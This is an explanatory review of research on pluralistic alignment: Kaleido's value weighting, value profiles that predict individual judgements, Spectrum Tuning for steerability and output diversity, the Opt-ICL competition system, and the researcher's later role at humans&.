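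People judged the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido model's labels of support or opposition for single entries correct 92.0% of the time, close to GPT-4's 93.1%. Kaleido's relevance scores are weaker, with a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the model's size, with the share of people who found a consideration relevant. Kaleido learned these scores by distinguishing the entries GPT-4 had written for a situation from those it had written for other situations, so a score estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed a consideration. Any bias in GPT-4's choice of considerations therefore carries over into the weights Kaleido uses to reach a verdict.

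The researchers also wrote ten plainly bad actions, including genocide, and ten plainly good ones to test Kaleido for false balance. It listed nothing in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones, which the researchers call limited evidence that it avoids false balance. Kaleido does less well on milder cases. In one of ten outputs picked at random for the appendix, it presents compassion as a reason to high-five someone because their dog has died.

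### From a person's judgements to a written profile

Kaleido can infer what honesty implies for a lie, but it has no information about which people put honesty first. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) added information about the individual. Sorensen did this work at Google DeepMind, where his co-authors included Verena Rieser, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, and Michiel Bakker and Michael Henry Tessler, who had worked on using AI to find common ground in political discussions. Sorensen credits sixteen people with inspiring him, including Gabriel, Bakker, Tessler and Tasioulas.

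The method uses two LLMs. The first, the encoder, reads some of a person's past judgements and writes a list of values that might explain them. Its instructions require an exhaustive list of general beliefs that would apply elsewhere, and allow speculation. The second, the decoder, receives only this list, called the value profile, and predicts how the person will judge something new. Suppose someone has marked several insults as toxic but not swearing. The profile might read "tolerates profanity; dislikes personal attacks", and the decoder should then predict that this person will not mark a comment cursing the weather as toxic.

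The researchers trained only the decoder, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They left the encoder unchanged partly to keep the profiles in ordinary language, since training the two together could have turned the text into a code that people couldn't read. They trained on data from half of the people in each dataset and tested on the other half.

They measured how much a profile helps by comparing prediction errors. For each new judgement, the loss is −log of the probability that the decoder gave to the answer the person chose, and H is the average loss. The usable information in a profile V about judgements Y of items X is the reduction in average loss:

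$$I(V \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V)$$

On OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, the decoder's loss was 0.987 with no information about the person and 0.870 with a profile, a reduction of 0.117. Giving the decoder up to 32 of the person's own answers instead reduced the loss by 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the information in the raw answers. The table shows this share for the four large datasets, with profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the percentage of judgements that the decoder predicted correctly.

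| Dataset | No information | All demographics | Profile | Raw judgements | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76% |
| DICES (toxic conversations) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2 | none | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94% |

Two smaller datasets, of British political opinions and chatbot preferences, gave results too noisy for firm conclusions.

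The headline finding is that profiles keep over 70% of the predictive information that the raw judgements add, but those judgements add fairly little. On the three datasets with human raters, the raw judgements removed 14 to 16% of the decoder's loss, and profiles removed 10 to 12%. The 94% figure comes from ValuePrism, where the "raters" are values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had labelled, rather than people. Recovering the value "honesty" from judgements that all follow from it is much easier than summarising a person.

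Demographics did worse than profiles on every dataset except OpinionQA. There, political ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, as one would expect of a political survey. On hate speech, 18 facts about each person, including race, gender and politics, added almost nothing. Combining demographics and profiles gave the best accuracy on OpinionQA, 62.4%, so the demographics contained information that the profiles lacked.

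The quality of the profile also depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, predictions based on profiles by two smaller Gemma models were worse than predictions made with no information.

### Sorting people by their values

A system doesn't need a separate profile for each person if a few profiles describe most people well enough. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles at random from each dataset and had the decoder predict every judgement under each one. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person was assigned the one that best fitted their past answers. A new person joins the group whose profile best fits their own past answers. Unlike earlier methods of grouping people by their answers, this one doesn't require them to have judged the same items.

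On DICES, two groups kept 60% of the information in the raw judgements and eight kept 93%, compared with 71% for individually written profiles. On OpinionQA, eight groups kept 77%, slightly more than individual profiles did. The paper interprets this as evidence that people fall into a few camps on these questions. It may also reflect a weakness in the first step, where an LLM writes a profile to explain someone's answers. A profile chosen because it predicts those answers can do better. Grouping people worked less well for hate speech, where two groups did not help and eight kept 46%.

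The groups predicted judgements better than the most informative single demographic question did, with no more groups than the question had answers. On OpinionQA, one of two groups was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the method was not given anyone's stated politics. The DICES groups cut across every demographic category and differed in how readily their members found a conversation toxic. One profile described a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other a strong reaction to hate speech.

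### What a profile leaves out

Summarising a person's judgements in a short text profile discards about a quarter of their predictive information on the datasets with human raters. On OpinionQA, a profile was about as predictive as eight of the person's raw answers. But people can read a profile and change it. To check that the wording drives the predictions, the researchers took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile with its prediction. In one pair, about refusing a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% with one that put the collective good first. Gemini matched 80 to 96% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. The test used the most sharply contrasting pairs and no human judges, so it can't show how well people would understand subtler differences.

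A list of values may not capture everything that distinguishes a person. When the team tried to predict how British participants would justify their opinions in their own words, raw examples helped, but profiles did not help significantly. Examples also show a person's style, such as a habit of opening with the same phrase. Alternatively, the decoder may have had too little training because the dataset was small.

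The paper acknowledges that a profile is a guess. Several sets of values could explain the same judgements, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Some guesses in the appendix go far beyond the evidence. For example, a Gemma model inferred from one person's ratings of hateful comments that the rater "is susceptible to conspiracy theories". People may also not want a system to infer and expose their values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles or correct the inferred ones. They also propose the groups, partly to avoid profiling individuals.

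They still consider profiles less likely than demographics to flatten groups, a problem the Roadmap paper warned about. They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by their values, since people can reflect on their values and endorse or reject them but don't choose their country of birth. Demographic data would still be needed to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

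Jiang led a further test of how well models can predict individuals, published in 2025 with Sorensen as a co-author. It used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics. A model read some of a person's statements and predicted that person's position on others. Leading models at the time were right in only 55 to 65% of cases. Demographic facts alone could not give a precise picture of someone's values, which agrees with the results on hate speech and DICES. The models were also more accurate for some populations than others, so a system that relied on such predictions would represent people unequally even if it treated everyone as an individual.

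## Training models to keep a range of answers, and the move to humans&

Putting a person's past judgements into words as a value profile loses some information. A model can also infer the pattern directly from the judgements, but only if a few examples can change its answers. Instruction tuning seems to weaken that ability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) measured this effect and proposed a different kind of further training to avoid it. Sorensen is the first author and Choi the last.

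### What instruction tuning takes away

In his Stanford lecture the same month, Sorensen asked the audience how many valid answers there are to "Tell me a joke". The number is enormous, yet an instruction-tuned model asked a hundred times may tell only a handful of different jokes. This is mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat a few answers when many are valid. Someone who wants one joke may never notice it, but it is an obstacle to getting fifty story ideas or thousands of varied examples for training another model.

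The other loss concerns what the paper calls in-context steerability, a model's ability to use new information in its prompt to override its usual expectations and produce a different pattern of answers. Not all examples in a prompt require this ability. Two sample translations only show a model which task to do, since it already knows how to translate. A user's ratings of five jokes, however, give the model information it could not have known. If the user liked the puns and disliked the rest, the model should expect the user to like the next pun, though five ratings are limited evidence.

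A coin with an unknown bias illustrates how much a prediction should change with evidence. Someone who starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely gives heads a 50% chance on the first flip. After 8 heads in 10 flips, that estimate should rise to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, rather than stay at 50% or jump to 99%.

The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They tried three prompt formats on the tuned versions and kept the best result, so the comparison should not have disadvantaged those versions. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what the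 tuning is for.

They then ran the same test on eight ordinary benchmarks with correct answers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could evidently still use examples, but they did badly when the examples had to change what they would otherwise have answered.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest two causes for the narrowing. One is reinforcement learning, and the other is that most tuning data has a single right answer. They did not test the models at successive stages of tuning, which would help separate the two, but the Roadmap paper's results for Alpaca and Tulu had already suggested that reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

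### How Spectrum Tuning works

The training data comes from Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks that the team built from over 40 existing and newly generated sources. Many tasks contain one person's answers to a series of questions, such as ratings of how toxic a conversation is. Others contain lists of interchangeable things, such as baby names or posts from a debating forum, or draws from a random process, such as flips of a biased coin. The team limited most sources to one or two thousand sequences so that no single source would dominate.

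Every task has the same format, with a description of the data, an input that gives the particular question, and an output that gives the answer. For a survey, the input might be "How important is religion in your life?" and the output "Not very". Baby names need no input, so the names directly follow the description, one after another.

To make a training sequence, the researchers take a description and add examples from that task in random order. The model then predicts the sequence token by token, as in pretraining, but only its predictions of the outputs, and of the marker that ends each output, count towards the loss:

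$$L = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

Here *z* is the description, and *x* and *y* are the inputs and outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and that output's input, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that would fit. With each further output it has more examples, and it does best by adjusting to them. The researchers leave the description out of a fifth of the sequences, so the model must work from the examples alone. They don't score the first output in those sequences, since nothing in the prompt would help to predict it.

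This loss penalises false confidence. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. A model that gives heads 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss is large whenever the coin lands tails. Both models have the same accuracy, 70%, because both rate heads as more likely. Training makes a single pass over 38,800 sequences, which discourages the model from memorising particular answers.

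Pretraining already rewards a model for matching the true frequencies, but the researchers suspect that more training of this kind helps because the data is shuffled. For example, one of their tasks asks for a random country in Asia. A pretrained model tends to favour countries that people write about often, and an instruction-tuned model often names the same one every time. In the training data, all the countries appear in random order, so a model can do well only by giving each an equal chance. The researchers present this as an intuition and have not yet tested the mechanism.

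### Steering and calibration

The team tested the models on tasks from sources not used in training. The table gives Gemma's average loss and its accuracy on four of the five multiple-choice tasks. In the number game, people see a few numbers and say whether another number belongs with them.

| Task | Spectrum-tuned | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | 1.36 (42.6%) | 1.50 (42.1%) | 4.10 (40.4%) |
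| Number game | 0.64 (70.2%) | 0.71 (64.3%) | 1.80 (65.6%) |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 1.43 (38.6%) | 1.62 (38.0%) | 4.94 (44.6%) |
| British political opinions | 2.47 (23.8%) | 2.50 (24.4%) | 10.5 (22.4%) |

Spectrum Tuning mostly matches pretrained models on steerability. Across the three model families, its accuracy was about the same as the pretrained version's in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, its loss was about the same in 28 comparisons, better in 4 and worse in 1.

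The exception is loss on multiple-choice tasks, where Spectrum Tuning won 14 of 15 comparisons and tied the other. Since accuracy hardly changed, most of this gain must come from better probabilities rather than better guesses. On the World Values Survey, a loss of 1.36 means that the spectrum-tuned Gemma typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 26%, against 22% for the pretrained version and under 2% for the instruction-tuned one. The difference is clearest on the chatbot task, where the instruction-tuned Gemma was the most accurate of the three but had by far the worst loss, because it was badly overconfident when it was wrong.

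The researchers also tested calibration directly and found a similar result. They grouped predictions by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On the World Values Survey, the average gap was 0.6 percentage points for the Spectrum-tuned Gemma, 1.5 for the pretrained one and 22.3 for the instruction-tuned one. Spectrum-tuned models had the smallest gap in 9 of 15 comparisons. The researchers argue that calibration matters in practice because an AI agent acting for someone should go ahead when it has good reason to be confident about what that person wants, and ask when it doesn't.

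### More answers that are also valid

Variety alone is easy to produce, since random text never repeats itself. The team therefore counted answers that were both valid and different from one another. They wrote 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, drew 100 answers from each model and called the number of distinct valid ones the yield. These are the averages over the three model families:

| Prompt | Spectrum-tuned | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
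|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples only | 42.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt only described the task, fewer than 20% of the pretrained models' answers were valid. The instruction-tuned models could do the task but repeated themselves, and for Gemma and Qwen only about one valid answer in twenty was distinct. Spectrum-tuned models gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. Once the prompt included examples, their advantage over pretrained models shrank to about five answers in a hundred. The method's main benefit, then, is that a user can get a pretrained model's variety by describing the task, without collecting examples.

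A simpler remedy for repetition is to raise the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities before it draws a token. The researchers tried eight temperatures, and Spectrum Tuning still had the highest yield when they chose the best one.

The results were more mixed on open-ended requests, for which annotators judged Gemma's replies to two sets of 100 prompts. On the first set, the Spectrum-tuned version had a significantly higher yield than both of the others. On the second, it did about as well as the pretrained version. Many prompts in the second set had exact requirements, such as answering in five words, which the Spectrum-tuned version often did not meet.

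### Matching a population

The last test was of distributional pluralism. On seven datasets, the researchers described a setting, asked a question and compared the model's probabilities with a known distribution. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance used in the Roadmap paper, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The average divergence was 0.069 for Spectrum-tuned models, 0.083 for pretrained ones and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. Spectrum-tuned models did better than their pretrained versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in 1. Sorensen and colleagues believe Spectrum Tuning is the first method to match known distributions better than pretrained models do on unfamiliar datasets.

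Some of the largest gains were on draws from an urn, where Gemma's score improved from 0.071 to 0.021. That task is new to the model but closely resembles the coin and card tasks it trained on. Gains were smaller on international opinion surveys, from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, and Qwen did not improve. On British political opinions, no model changed much. So the evidence that the method helps models represent populations of people is weaker than the average suggests.

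These scores also leave out any probability a model puts on invalid answers. Pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% there. In practice, that increase may matter more than the small improvement in the match.

### What the method costs

Spectrum-tuned models do about as well as pretrained models on general benchmarks and worse than instruction-tuned ones. They don't work as chat assistants without some prompting, and people would probably still prefer a single reply from an instruction-tuned model. The researchers tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters. They think their models were undertrained, because using smaller batches later improved yield and how well the models matched target distributions.

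The team raises the possibility that giving the one best reply and keeping a range of replies are fundamentally in conflict, in which case developers might need two models or a way of combining them. One of the paper's experiments is mildly encouraging. When the team started from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones, the model matched distributions just as well (0.069) and the yield from descriptions was nearly as high (33.4). So instruction tuning hadn't permanently destroyed the variety, although this doesn't show that a model can have variety and good chat behaviour at once.

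Another experiment tested whether the choice of training data matters when the format stays the same. Training on 3,900 sequences from ordinary tasks with correct answers gave a yield from descriptions of 12.7, while training on the same number from Spectrum Suite gave 21.8. The Spectrum Suite data clearly helps, though this smaller set was not enough to beat pretrained models at matching distributions.

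Spectrum tuning also has a safety drawback, because a tuned model tries to follow any description and examples, whatever they contain. The same is true of pretrained models, which is one reason companies may keep their most capable ones private. The researchers released tuned versions only of models whose pretrained weights were already public, and they left adding refusals to later work. The method currently doesn't restrict which perspectives a model can reflect, although the Roadmap raised the question of which ones it should be able to.

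### Predicting one rater at a time

In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) used an early version of Spectrum Tuning in a system that predicts individual judgements. They entered it in Learning With Disagreements, a competition with four datasets of items on which people disagree. One task was to predict how a particular person rated an item, and the other was to predict the spread of everybody's ratings.

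The system starts with a Spectrum-tuned Gemma 3 and trains it further on the competition's data, with each sequence holding one person's ratings. To predict a rating, it gives the model a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens containing the person's demographics, as many of their past ratings as fit, and then the new item. It uses the model's probability for each possible rating. For the second task, it averages these probabilities over the people who rated the item. On two datasets, it also mixes in its single best guesses.

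On rating scales, the model submits the median rating as its single answer, not the most likely one. Suppose it gives a sarcasm rating of 1 a probability of 40%, and ratings of 3 and 4 a probability of 30% each. Answering 1 would be off by 1.5 points on average, while answering 3 would be off by 1.1.

Opt-ICL won both tasks by average rank. The table lists its errors on the individual task, where lower is better. The last column shows the errors of a version without Spectrum Tuning.

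| Dataset | Raters | Opt-ICL | Best rival | Always the commonest answer | No Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.239 | 0.157 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.120 |
| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 4 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.247 |

Opt-ICL won the competition through consistency across datasets, though another team had much lower errors on the two small ones. On the irony dataset, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Spectrum Tuning made a significant difference only on irony, and Sorensen and Choi say they don't know why. Further training on the competition's data helped on both large datasets.

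The past ratings mattered most. With one example instead of many, errors rose on every dataset, such as from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm. This held even on the paraphrase data, where the prompt included an identifier for each rater and the model had already trained on that rater's judgements. Demographics added almost nothing, as with value profiles on hate speech. The runner-up system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also shows an LLM a person's past answers, predicts that person's rating and combines the predictions, with most of the effort going into choosing which examples to show.

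Opt-ICL picks its examples at random and can't use those that don't fit in the prompt. In the irony test, each prompt held about 16 ratings, though the average rater had supplied about 120. Opt-ICL is also slow. The irony test took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor, or about 4.5 seconds per rating, though the researchers had done little to speed it up.

### The dissertation as a whole

Sorensen put these two papers together as the fourth chapter of his dissertation, after the Roadmap's definitions and the chapter on values written as text. The methods become more general as the dissertation proceeds. Kaleido responds to a named value, the value-profile decoder responds to a description of a person, and a Spectrum-tuned model should respond to any description or set of examples. He calls in-context steerability a generalisation of steerable pluralism. In the introduction, he also gives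 a reason for pluralism that applies even to a single person. A person's values are incomplete and change over time, so a system that pursues one fixed objective could serve that person badly.

His summary of the results is somewhat generous. According to the abstract, Spectrum Tuning improves instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. This is true compared with pretrained models, but instruction-tuned models, which most people use, still follow instructions better. The claim that the individual-judgement system advanced the state of the art is based on the competition, where Spectrum Tuning played a small part.

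### humans&

Sorensen's CV lists him as a member of technical staff and part of the founding team at humans&, but doesn't describe his work there. Noah Goodman, who worked with him on value profiles, co-founded the company.

The company raised $480 million in January 2026. According to Newcomer, a publication that covers startups, the investors included Jeff Bezos, Nvidia and GV, and the founders came from companies including Google, Anthropic and xAI. They aim to build models that help people work together, and an early project was a messaging app with AI built in.

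In 2026 humans& introduced Persimmon, a model that simulates people, and Ampersand, a collaborator that the company trained against such simulations. Sorensen's research is clearly relevant to this method, whatever his part in these models, because if the simulated people all behave like a few common types, the training will do little to prepare a collaborator for anyone else.
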